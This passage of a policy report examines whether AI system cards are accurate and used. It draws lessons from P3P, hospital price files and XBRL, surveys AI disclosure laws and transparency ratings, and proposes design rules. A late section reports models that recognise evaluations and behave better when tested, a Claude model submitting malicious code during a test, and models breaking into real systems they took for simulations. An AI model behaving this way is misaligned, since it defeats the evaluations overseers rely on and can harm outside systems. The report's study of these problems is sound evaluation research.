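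Some public bodies have written their own forms instead of relying on developers' cards. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has an AI FactSheet with 23 questions for suppliers about a system's design, data, testing and intended use. Hundreds of suppliers and more than 300 public organisations have used it. The questions are open-ended, so the answers are hard for software to compare. But public bodies designed the form around what they need to know, and suppliers who want to sell to them have a reason to complete it.

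The known readers of full system cards are mostly specialists. Commentators such as Zvi Mowshowitz review them at length, and researchers collect and grade them. Governments read them too. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration compared two of Meta's model cards in its 2024 report.

There is no good public evidence that insurers use system cards to set premiums, that outside evaluators use them to decide what to test, or that AI agents consult them when choosing tools. There is also no documented case of a large customer rejecting a model because of its card. Some of this may happen in private, since companies seldom publish their purchasing decisions. The release gate that Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose would have software read system cards, but it is still a proposal.

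### Is one powerful reader enough?

A supporter of structured system cards might answer that the cards don't need many readers. If one government or very large customer refused to buy any AI system without a structured card, developers would publish them even if nobody else read them.

The earlier standards support this as far as adoption goes, since Microsoft, Google and Apple each pushed many companies into publishing disclosures.

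Companies had little reason to provide more than Internet Explorer or Apple checked. Most sites that sent Internet Explorer a compact policy did not provide a full one, and many developers gave Apple a completed form with wrong answers. Cranor reports that Fran Maier, TRUSTe's president, thought consumers' disregard for P3P had also encouraged companies not to comply with it.

A standard that relies on one reader is also vulnerable if that reader's plans change, as happened to P3P when Microsoft dropped it. A group of buyers such as the GovAI Coalition reduces this risk, because the form would survive if a few members left. Joining together also gives small public bodies some of the bargaining power that the techUK workshop found lacking.

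A reader with the power to act on a disclosure can be a poor judge of its accuracy. Internet Explorer accepted a meaningless policy from Amazon. University researchers exposed the policy, but they had no power over Amazon and depended on Microsoft to act on what they found.

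## Whether a legal duty makes disclosures accurate

Regulators took no public action over false P3P policies in the standard's first decade, but the lack of legal backing may not be the only reason such standards fail. In the US, listed companies have had to file their accounts in a machine-readable format since 2009, and hospitals have had to publish machine-readable price files since 2021. Both mandates greatly increased publication, although hospitals needed years of warnings. Neither the threat of fines nor a signature has yet been shown to make the contents true.

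### Five kinds of price

A US hospital charges different prices for the same service depending on who pays, and hospitals used to treat the prices they agreed with insurers as secret. The Affordable Care Act required them to publish their charges. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces this duty, has required a machine-readable file from each hospital since 1 January 2021. GAO's *Health Care Transparency* (2024), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes the five kinds of price that the file must give for every service. An invented entry might look like this:

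```
service:                knee MRI scan
list price:             $2,400
cash price:             $1,100
agreed with Insurer A:  $900
agreed with Insurer B:  $1,350
lowest agreed price:    $900
highest agreed price:   $1,350
```

CMS hoped that insurers and employers would use the files to bargain for lower prices. Hospitals must also show patients the prices of at least 300 services that people can plan in advance, or offer an online tool that estimates them.

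The agreed prices are descriptive statements. If the hospital's contract with Insurer B sets the price at $1,350 and an employee types $1,530 in the disclosure, Insurer B still pays $1,350. The hospital loses nothing, so it may never notice the error.

### How many hospitals complied

CMS officials estimated that 27% of hospitals fully complied in February 2021 and 70% in November 2022. *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule*, an audit by the health department's Office of Inspector General, found that 37 of the 100 hospitals examined broke the rule, 34 of them because of the machine-readable file. From this sample, the auditors estimated that 46% of the 5,879 hospitals covered did not comply. The estimate is higher than 37% because the sample was stratified, so some groups of hospitals count for more than others.

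In early 2023, a campaign group, PatientRightsAdvocate.org, reported that 24.5% of 2,000 hospitals fully complied. The American Hospital Association called that analysis flawed and pointed to CMS's figure of 70%. Both organisations have an interest in the answer, and the group counted a hospital as compliant only if it met every requirement.

CMS reviewed 1,746 hospitals from 2021 to 2023 and took action against 1,287. The proportion is high partly because the agency mostly followed up complaints. About a third of the cases closed by May 2024 involved hospitals with no file, and in more than 40% the file lacked some of the required prices. CMS usually sent a warning first and then demanded a plan to correct the faults. It fined only hospitals that still did not act, up to $5,500 a day (about $2 million a year) for the largest.

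Only about one hospital in 200 reached that stage. CMS's *Enforcement Actions* lists 28 penalty notices between June 2022 and February 2026, six of them under review.

### A fixed template and a named official

For the first three and a half years the files had to be machine-readable, but each hospital could choose its own layout. One might put insurers in columns and another in rows, and some left out the billing codes that identify a service. Companies that sell price data had to clean up the files before anyone could compare them. On 1 July 2024 CMS made a standard template compulsory. It also offered hospitals a free online validator and required them to link to the file from the bottom of their home pages.

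Compliance eventually rose to 49% of 2,000 hospitals, up from 21% in the previous count, according to PatientRightsAdvocate.org (2026) in *New Report*. The group mostly credits CMS's detailed technical instructions, answers to common questions and webinars, which helped hospitals with file formats and access. CMS had fined only 15 hospitals at the time of the earlier count, which CMS's list of fines dates to the second half of 2024. The template was therefore already compulsory at that point, so hospitals seem to have needed help and reminders as well as a rule.

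The improvement was mainly in validity. Only 18% of the hospitals gave prices in dollars for at least half of their services. Many of the others published formulas, usually without the information needed to calculate the prices.

Warnings can also be about very small faults. Associated Press' *Hospitals warned to provide more price information or face fines* (2026) reports that more than 500 hospitals had received letters or demands for a plan since April. One of them, MD Anderson Cancer Center, said its letter concerned "a minor formatting issue involving a date field". The hospital quickly fixed it. A program can find thousands of faults like that, but it cannot tell from the file alone whether a listed price of $900 matches the contract.

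To improve accuracy, CMS required hospitals from July 2024 to include a statement in each file affirming that it was accurate and complete. Some data users GAO interviewed thought this was too weak. In a later request for comments, CMS described the affirmation as useful assurance of a hospital's good faith, but asked what else would make the files accurate.

CMS's *CY 2026 OPPS and Ambulatory Surgical Center Final Rule* (2025) requires hospitals to attest that the information in their files is "true, accurate, and complete" to the best of their knowledge and belief. Each file must also name the chief executive, president or senior official responsible for it. These requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, and CMS began enforcing them on 1 April. A named executive has more reason to ask how staff produced the numbers. But the attestation covers only what the signer knows and believes,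 so the employee who maintained Norwell's file could have signed it without lying.

### Prices that nobody checked

GAO found that CMS checked whether hospitals had posted the required prices but did not routinely check whether the prices were accurate. CMS officials said that the statute did not require them to check accuracy and that they lacked the staff to do it. CMS had never fined a hospital for incomplete or inaccurate data. Some people GAO interviewed had seen knee replacements priced at more than $1 million. Neither GAO nor the inspector general compared posted prices with contracts, so their audits do not show what share of the prices is wrong.

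GAO suggested two methods that would take less work than checking everything. CMS could examine a random sample of hospitals, as it already does for data on the quality of care, and the chance of being selected would encourage the rest to be more careful. It could also compare hospitals' files with the price files that insurers have had to publish since 2022, much as an advertising buyer compares ads.txt with sellers.json. Two data companies told GAO that they already checked the two sets of files against each other.

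CMS has since moved in this direction. It now requires hospitals' files to include national identifier numbers, which make them easier to match with insurers' files. GAO notes that in June 2026 CMS reported piloting automated checks for suspicious or missing data.

Another part of the 2026 rule may improve accuracy more than the signature does. When an agreed price is a percentage or a formula, the hospital must report what it was actually paid, using electronic records of insurers' payments over the previous 12 to 15 months. If an insurer paid $9,000, $10,000, $12,000 and $15,000 for four operations, the median falls between $10,000 and $12,000, and the hospital must enter the higher of the two. It must also enter the 10th and 90th percentiles and the number of payments. An auditor with the same records could repeat the calculation, whereas the estimate hospitals previously reported left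 them more room for judgement.

The Federal Trade Commission has also warned two dozen hospital systems that incomplete or misleading price disclosures could break consumer protection law (Hughes, 2026, *FTC escalates price transparency crackdown with warning letters to hospitals*). A case under that law would punish a hospital for misleading people rather than for a missing column, but so far the commission has only sent letters.

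GAO's interviewees said that patients rarely looked at the prices, and that insurers and employers had used the files only occasionally, for example to show that a rival was paying less. Use was limited partly because the data was poor and partly because many hospitals are too important locally for an insurer to drop. In 2022, the Congressional Budget Office expected price transparency to reduce prices only very slightly.

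### Company accounts in XBRL

XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a format that labels each figure in a company's accounts so that software can identify it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, required it from the largest companies in 2009 and from the rest by 2011. Companies choose the labels, or tags, from a shared dictionary of accounting terms. If Norwell were a listed company and its accounts showed revenue of 412.5 in a table headed "in millions of dollars", the tag would contain roughly this:

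```
term:          Revenues
company:       Norwell
period:        1 January to 31 December 2025
currency:      US dollars
number shown:  412.5
scale:         6  (multiply by 1,000,000)
```

Software would read this as $412,500,000. If an employee entered a scale of 3, software would read $412,500, but anyone looking at the page would still see the right figure. Companies also enter positive numbers as negative, pick a term with a slightly different meaning, or invent their own term when the dictionary already has a suitable one. Custom terms are allowed, but they make companies harder to compare.

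Early filings had many mistakes. In *Does It Add Up?* (2010), Debreceny and colleagues found figures that did not add up in roughly a quarter of the first filings from about 400 of the largest companies. In *XBRL Mandate* (2013), Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng counted 4,260 errors in 4,532 filings and found that the number per filing fell as companies gained experience.

Besides these tagging errors, the accounts themselves can be false, as in accounting fraud, and perfect tagging would only help spread the false figures. Outside auditors examine a listed company's annual accounts, but the SEC does not require them to examine the tags.

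### Practice, liability and validation

The evidence best supports practice as a cause of the improvement, since errors fell with each filing a company made. Stricter liability is a less likely cause, because most of the filings that Du and colleagues studied probably came from companies whose liability was still limited. The SEC limited companies' legal liability for tagging errors during their first two years, if they acted in good faith and promptly corrected any mistakes they found. It ended this protection for everyone in October 2014.

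Automatic validation has probably helped too, though its effect is hard to separate from the effect of practice. The SEC's filing system tests the format of each submission, and since late 2015 a committee run by the industry group XBRL US has published free rules that catch likely errors, such as a negative number where only a positive one makes sense. But if Norwell used the wrong scale for every figure in a table, the figures would still add up, so checking the totals would miss the error. A validator also can't check totals if a company omits the required links showing which figures add up to them. In 2014 the SEC published a letter to companies that had done this.

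Companies originally filed a separate XBRL copy of their accounts, which could differ from the readable version. Between 2019 and 2021 the SEC phased in Inline XBRL, a format that removed this source of error by putting the tags inside the readable document. Companies can still tag a number with the wrong scale or term.

The tags are also easier to check than hospital prices, because anyone can compare them with the published accounts, while contracts between hospitals and insurers are mostly private. Readers could likewise compare a structured system card with a PDF published alongside it. They could catch a refusal rate that was copied wrongly, but not one that the developer had measured badly.

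### What the law requires of AI developers

By December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had all passed laws requiring documentation from some AI developers:

| Duty | Format | Who sees it | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: technical documentation for high-risk systems | Contents listed, no schema | Authorities and assessors | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | December 2027 or August 2028 |
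| EU: documentation for general-purpose models | Optional form in the Code of Practice | Regulators on request; partly business customers | €15 million or 3% | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| EU: summary of training content | Six-page Word template | Public | €15 million or 3% | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California: SB 53 | None set | Public, with redactions | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
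| California: AB 2013 | None set | Public | None of its own | January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | None set | Public, with redactions; state officials | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

For large companies, the EU limit is whichever of the two amounts is higher. None of these duties requires a record that software can compare across developers. The EU's template is a Word file, which a program can open, but the answers are largely free text.

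The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, are the most detailed. Golpayegani and colleagues found that the Act describes most of the contents of the required documentation only in general terms, and in 2024 they knew of no work on a European standard for it. The duty was to begin in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed it. A company that answers authorities' requests with incorrect or misleading information will face a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

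Developers of general-purpose AI models already have to keep technical documentation. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a form for this, which covers matters such as the model's design, training data and energy use. Some answers are only for regulators, and others are for companies that build products on the model. The European Commission's AI Office can demand the documentation, and developers risk a fine if they give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

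These developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the template, which covers public and private datasets, material collected from websites, users' data and synthetic data. After an exhaustive search, they found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although several major developers had released new models. The AI Office could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Act has no separate penalty for lying in a summary, so the AI Office would have to argue that publishing a false summary does not fulfil the duty.

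SB 53 comes closest to regulating system cards. It applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face stricter rules and must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that includes a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law expressly lets them put this report in a system card. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore be penalized for a false claim about safeguards against biological weapons, but probably not for an inflated score on an ordinary coding test.

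New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar and also penalises false statements. AB 2013 covers many more developers and requires them to summarise a system's training data, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. It has no penalty clause, but California could probably sue under its general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

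For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine would be €600 million, while a $1 million penalty under SB 53 would be about half an hour's revenue. The SB 53 penalty alone is therefore a weak deterrent, although the state could allege several violations and a public case would also damage the company's reputation.

No penalty under any of these laws is publicly known. The RAISE Act and the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and the EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. CMS waited 17 months to issue its first fines against hospitals and has focused on gaps in their files since then, which suggests that the first cases under the AI laws will also concern missing documents.

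### What regulators can check from outside

Legal duties help adoption most, because a regulator can see from a company's website whether it has published a disclosure. Even so, companies may wait to publish one until someone enforces the duty. Most US federal websites still had no P3P policy in 2006, although the law required one.

Validity improves when the law also sets a schema and the regulator gives companies tools to meet it. The US hospital rules lacked a common layout until 2024, and most laws on AI developers still lack one. Without a common layout, California's attorney general cannot use a program to find every report that omits outside testing, so someone has to read them.

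To check whether a disclosure is accurate, a regulator needs a second source, such as insurers' payment records or a company's printed accounts. SB 53 makes some false statements unlawful, but it does not require developers to have an outsider repeat their tests. A whistleblower may supply the evidence instead, and the law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

The AI Act provides for one machine-readable public record, an EU database in which providers must register most high-risk systems. It will hold basic facts such as the provider's name and the system's purpose and status. Software could use it to detect that an employer's hiring system is unregistered, but each provider will supply the description of its own system.

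## What AI developers disclose now and how much of it can be checked

Researchers have graded AI developers' public documents in several ways, and the same company can rank last by one method and near the top by another. The grades mostly measure how much a developer discloses. Checking whether a disclosure is true requires testing the model or inspecting the developer's records, and few developers publish enough for outsiders to repeat the developer's own tests.

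### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are the large, general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop them on 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and cost. Another 30 cover the model and its release, including tests of its capabilities and risks. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

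The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their draft scores or disclose more, and scores rose by almost ten points on average.

The final average was 40.69, rounded down to 40 in the paper's abstract. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

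The fall from 58 to 40 is a poor measure of how much companies changed, because most of the Index changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones, sometimes making them stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 with an incomplete description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

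The mix of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the Index and scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them the average would have been about 49, and the fall about half as large. Five companies from the 2024 edition did not appear. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. In 2024 companies used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so the drop in participation probably lowered scores as well.

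Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its model card for Gemini 2.5 late.

The Index also shows how many companies published test results, and how many released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests:

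| Type of test | Companies that published results | Companies that released code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 |
| Risks | 4 of 13 | 1 |
| Effect of safeguards built into the model | 3 of 13 | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the gap between the first two rows. Good capability scores help sell a model, while publishing its risks may help someone sue the developer.

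None of the 13 companies reported how much its training data overlapped with its capability tests. An outsider who repeats a test and gets the same score therefore cannot tell whether the model solved the problems or had been trained on the answers.

Companies earn points for disclosing information even if no one can confirm it. IBM said its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. The amounts it gave add up to the total, but an outsider would need IBM's accounts to check them.

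### Why xAI scores 14 in one rating and 80% in another

The *AI Transparency Atlas* by Mamirov and colleagues rated xAI far higher, at about 80%. It gave Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta about the same rating, although Meta scored only 31 in the Index.

Part of the difference is timing. Wan and colleagues assessed Grok 3, xAI's main model in May 2025. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed leading developers' documents that December, including the card for Grok 4.1, which xAI had published a month earlier. That card focuses on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses.

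Those topics also count for far more in the Atlas, where the sections on safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of the score. In the Index, the indicators on risks and on safeguards built into the model are worth ten points in total. The Index gives 34 points to training data, computing power and other inputs, and xAI earned only one of them. The Atlas's sections on training data, hardware, software and energy make up 20% of its score.

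The Index and the Atlas also differ in the proof they require. In the Index, a company earns a point for a reproducible test only if it releases its code and prompts. In the Atlas, three language models vote on how fully the public documents cover each topic, so a detailed account of a test that nobody can repeat could get full marks.

Language models may also grade too generously. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to help research the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, it found information on 13 indicators per company that the human team had missed, and missed information on eight that the team had found. But it also returned passages that only looked relevant, and the researchers often needed expert knowledge to reject them. No human grades are reported for comparison, so the size of any such error in the Atlas is unknown.

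These differences can explain why the two ratings diverge so much, although nobody has rescored the same documents both ways to measure how much each difference contributes. The Atlas is more useful for checking whether a developer discusses safety, and the Index is more useful for checking whether it reveals how it built the model and who uses it. Even the Atlas shows large gaps in safety information. Across its 50 models, developers lost 74% of the available points for deceptive behaviour, 62% for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 58% for child safety.

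### Training-data summaries before and after enforcement

The training-content summaries that the EU AI Act requires should be easier to compare, because all developers must use the same template. Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 checks. They scored each check 1, 0.5 or 0, gave more weight to the important ones, and combined the results into two grades. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can find and understand it, so that they can enforce their rights over their work or personal data.

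Their March 2026 assessment covered the five documents they had found in January. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, at 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Three other small developers also did fairly well, although one of them, Bria AI, had little to disclose because it trained only on licensed data.

The fifth document, a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 33% and 25%. The researchers were not sure Microsoft meant it as the required summary. The document's answer to a question about using public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

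Correctness counts towards the transparency grade, but Blankvoort and colleagues scored only the documents, without checking them against the training data. They could spot an answer in the wrong field, but not a dataset that a developer had secretly left out.

The largest developers were slower to publish. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary in the required format. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which lists broad categories such as synthetic data and data Google generates in the course of its business.

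Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to impose fines. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab published the results of a new search in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab is a Dublin research group that includes two of the researchers behind the March assessment. In its running audit, *GPAI Training Transparency*, it has since found 80 summaries and listed another 46 models that seem to need one.

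The contents are much weaker than one would expect from the numbers. Small developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative still get the best grades, while all six of OpenAI's graded summaries and all eight of Anthropic's got D+ for usefulness. In August the AI Accountability Lab accused most developers of ticking boxes to avoid their real obligations. The grades show that the summaries are thin, but they are weaker evidence that developers meant to avoid their obligations.

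Several of the faults it describes make the summaries harder to check. Most developers say they used Common Crawl's collection of web pages, but not which dated edition. With the date, a publisher could look up whether that edition included its pages. The template also asks which websites a developer's own crawlers visited, but the lab found no developer that had named any. Microsoft says it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, which would be true whether it used them or not.

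The European Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for more information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that listing a dataset's contents will make developers accountable while the practices, standards and reasoning behind their systems stay hidden.

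The three ratings rank the same developers differently:

| Developer | Index, 2025 | Atlas, 2025 | EU summaries, 2026 (transparency / usefulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | About 80% | C or C+ / D+ |
| Meta | 31 | About 80% | C / D+ |
| xAI | 14 | About 80% | C or C+ / C |

IBM earned every available point for training data in the Index, yet the AI Accountability Lab could not find summaries for four of its newer Granite models. The lab calls its list preliminary, and some summaries are hard to find, so IBM may have published them somewhere obscure. Still, a high score for one model does not guarantee that the developer will document the next one as well.

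### Who could check each claim

A system card usually mixes claims that a customer could test in an afternoon with claims that nobody outside the company could test at all. The table sorts some typical ones:

| Claim | Who could check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark | Anyone with access to the model | The same questions, model version and settings |
| How often the model guesses | Anyone with access to the model | Questions with known answers |
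| Refusal rate with some safeguards off | An evaluator with inside access | The prompts, and the model without those safeguards |
| Overlap between training data and tests | An evaluator with inside access | The training data |
| How much AI speeds up the developer's own research | An evaluator with inside access | Internal records and staff |
| That the card leaves out no unfavourable test | Only the developer | Certainty that the list of tests is complete |
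| What the developer expects of its next model | Only the developer | Knowledge of what its managers believe |

Developers can make many of these claims easier to check. For example, Anthropic could let an evaluator repeat the test behind Claude Opus 5's 89.00% refusal rate by sharing the 61 prompts and the version of the model it tested. An outsider with only the prompts would have to run them through the public product, which may have safeguards that the tested model lacked, so a different result would not show that the published figure was wrong.

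Five of the 13 companies in the Index let anyone download their main model. Outsiders can run these models without the safeguards of the company's online service, and the company cannot change the downloaded copy. DeepSeek scored 32 in the Index, but researchers can test its R1 model more thoroughly than they can test many models from higher-scoring companies. They still cannot see what data DeepSeek trained it on.

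Selective reporting is harder to detect. Suppose Norwell runs 20 safety tests on its assistant and publishes the 12 with the best results. Outsiders could repeat all 12 and confirm every figure, but they could not tell that the other eight existed. An inside evaluator might find those eight in the company's files, but could not rule out that records of other tests had been deleted.

### Measuring how often a model guesses

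Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures a "hallucination rate" for AI models. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share on which it guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

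The firm needs only access to the models and a set of questions with known answers. If a developer's system card claimed that its model rarely guesses, a customer could compare the claim with these figures or run a similar test. The models' results are not exactly comparable, because the firm ran GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at a setting called "high". But a difference as large as that between 59% and 4% matters to anyone who relies on a model for facts.

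The name "hallucination rate" can mislead people who do not know the definition. Suppose two invented models each answer 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 400 |
| Questions not answered correctly | 200 | 600 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong answers given | 120 | 180 |

Model A has twice the hallucination rate but gives a third fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. A buyer who saw only the rates would probably pick Model B.

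### What a single score leaves out

An accurate score can also hide how unreliable a model is. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

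If a model had a 97% chance of being right on each try, and the tries were independent, it would get five in a row right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). Real errors tend to cluster on certain questions, so this calculation only illustrates how both figures can be true.

Either figure could appear in a system card as "accuracy". The single-try score means two to four failures per hundred questions, and the consistent score means 14. The first may matter more to a student who asks a question once, but a company whose customers ask the same question in hundreds of ways needs the second. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance without showing its worst.

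The consistent score can mislead buyers as well. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it may be harder than everyday use. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a company using a model only for text could expect fewer errors. Buyers need to know which kinds of question a model failed, as well as how many.

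### What METR found inside Anthropic

Some of the most important claims in developers' safety documents concern work that outsiders never see, such as how much a company's AI speeds up the company's own research. This matters because fast progress could leave less time to find and fix dangers. A customer who tests the finished model cannot tell how much of the work of building it earlier models did.

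In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal company data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review published the same month, METR found that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated the acceleration.

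The August report was public, but no one could have established without inside information that it understated the speed-up. METR's criticism shows that an outside evaluator with enough access can publicly disagree with a developer on an important point. The criticism does not mean that Anthropic intended to mislead anyone, since the effect of AI on research is hard to measure.

Readers still have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster, which may be a good reason to withhold it. Readers now rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR has less reason than Anthropic to play down the acceleration, but it still depended on Anthropic for the data.

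Days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its amended S-1 (November 2026), a filing for investors, it said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR could check the rate of progress against records, but outsiders can check the expectation only by waiting to see whether it comes true.

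Inside evaluations are far from universal. Only five of the 13 companies in the Index named the outside parties they hired to assess risks, and readers cannot tell from the names how much access those evaluators had.

### When models recognise tests

Even an honest test by an outside evaluator can give the wrong result if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model helps with 1% of harmful requests when it detects a test and 10% when it does not. If it detects 80% of the tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, it will help with about 9.6% of harmful requests in actual use.

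The developer could publish the 2.8% in good faith. An outsider who repeated the test with the same prompts would get the same result, because the model would recognize the same prompts as tests. Repeating a test can expose a mistake or a lie by the developer, but not an error caused by the model detecting the test.

The problem seems to be growing in at least some new models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this finding, which gives readers a reason to doubt the company's own test results.

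The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had the same difficulty with Claude. During one of its tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario with other models, newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether the newer models are safer or only behave better when they detect a test.

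Models can also mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that behaves recklessly in a simulation may therefore do the same in a real system it mistakes for a simulation.

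Evaluators can make tests more realistic or search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. But a model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them, so the absence of such remarks proves little. Comparing test results with records of real use is a better check. Developers hold most of those records and have good privacy reasons not to publish users' conversations. They also disclose little else about use. None of the 13 companies in the Index gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

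## How to design a system card that is accurate and used

Ten design rules would make system cards more likely to be accurate and used. Some rest on things that researchers have measured, while others are inferences from how earlier standards failed:

| Rule | Main support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Name a reader that will refuse a missing or invalid card | Thousands of companies published P3P codes to get past Internet Explorer's filter | Measured for adoption, not for accuracy |
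| Reject by default | The same filter accepted 98% of faulty codes | Faults measured; benefit of rejecting inferred |
| Keep a small core of exactly defined fields | Companies often confused P3P's five similar purposes | Confusion measured; remedy inferred |
| Separate "not tested", "not disclosed" and "not applicable" | Intended use was blank in 97,940 AI records, probably because of a software fault | Inferred |
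| Give the version, method, date, tries and tester for every result | One model scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same test | Measured |
| Generate records from test logs | Software that drafts AI records did best on facts it could copy | Small test; effect on accuracy inferred |
| Compare each record with another party's | Comparing ads.txt with sellers.json exposed mismatches on about half of ordinary sites | Measured for finding errors, not for fixing them |
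| Carry suppliers' records into the product's card | Most data missing from game and education apps' privacy labels went to third parties | Cause measured; remedy inferred |
| Keep a public log of corrections | App developers rarely updated their privacy labels | Inferred |
| Audit a random sample and publish the error rate | Sites with a TRUSTe seal had faulty P3P codes as often as others | Inferred |

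Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of disclosure, so applying it to system cards always takes some inference.

### A reader who can refuse

Before choosing the fields of a schema, its designers should settle who will refuse a product with a missing or invalid card. For example, a group of pharmacies might agree to buy an AI system for answering customers' questions only if its card records how often it gives wrong answers. The designers would then know which test results to ask for, and developers would know which sales they would lose by leaving them out.

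Software can already read some results. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes how developers can store test scores alongside a model in small structured files, which programs and AI agents can look up through an interface. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that agents could download a system's card from a public address and apply preset safety standards before using the system. But Hugging Face requires only the test, the task and the score. The date, the source and notes on the method are optional, so a file could meet the site's rules without giving a careful buyer enough information to rely on the score.

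Refusing a system can hurt the buyer more than the developer, especially if no other system can do the job. Buying jointly reduces this risk, as it does for the GovAI Coalition's members. Delay can also make rejection harder. By 2010, Microsoft could not have rejected faulty P3P policies without breaking many websites. Buyers could announce a date, send developers warnings for the first few months, and then reject by default.

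Rejecting cards with blank fields by default forces developers to make specific claims. It also gives them a reason to invent answers rather than lose a sale, so buyers need ways to catch false answers.

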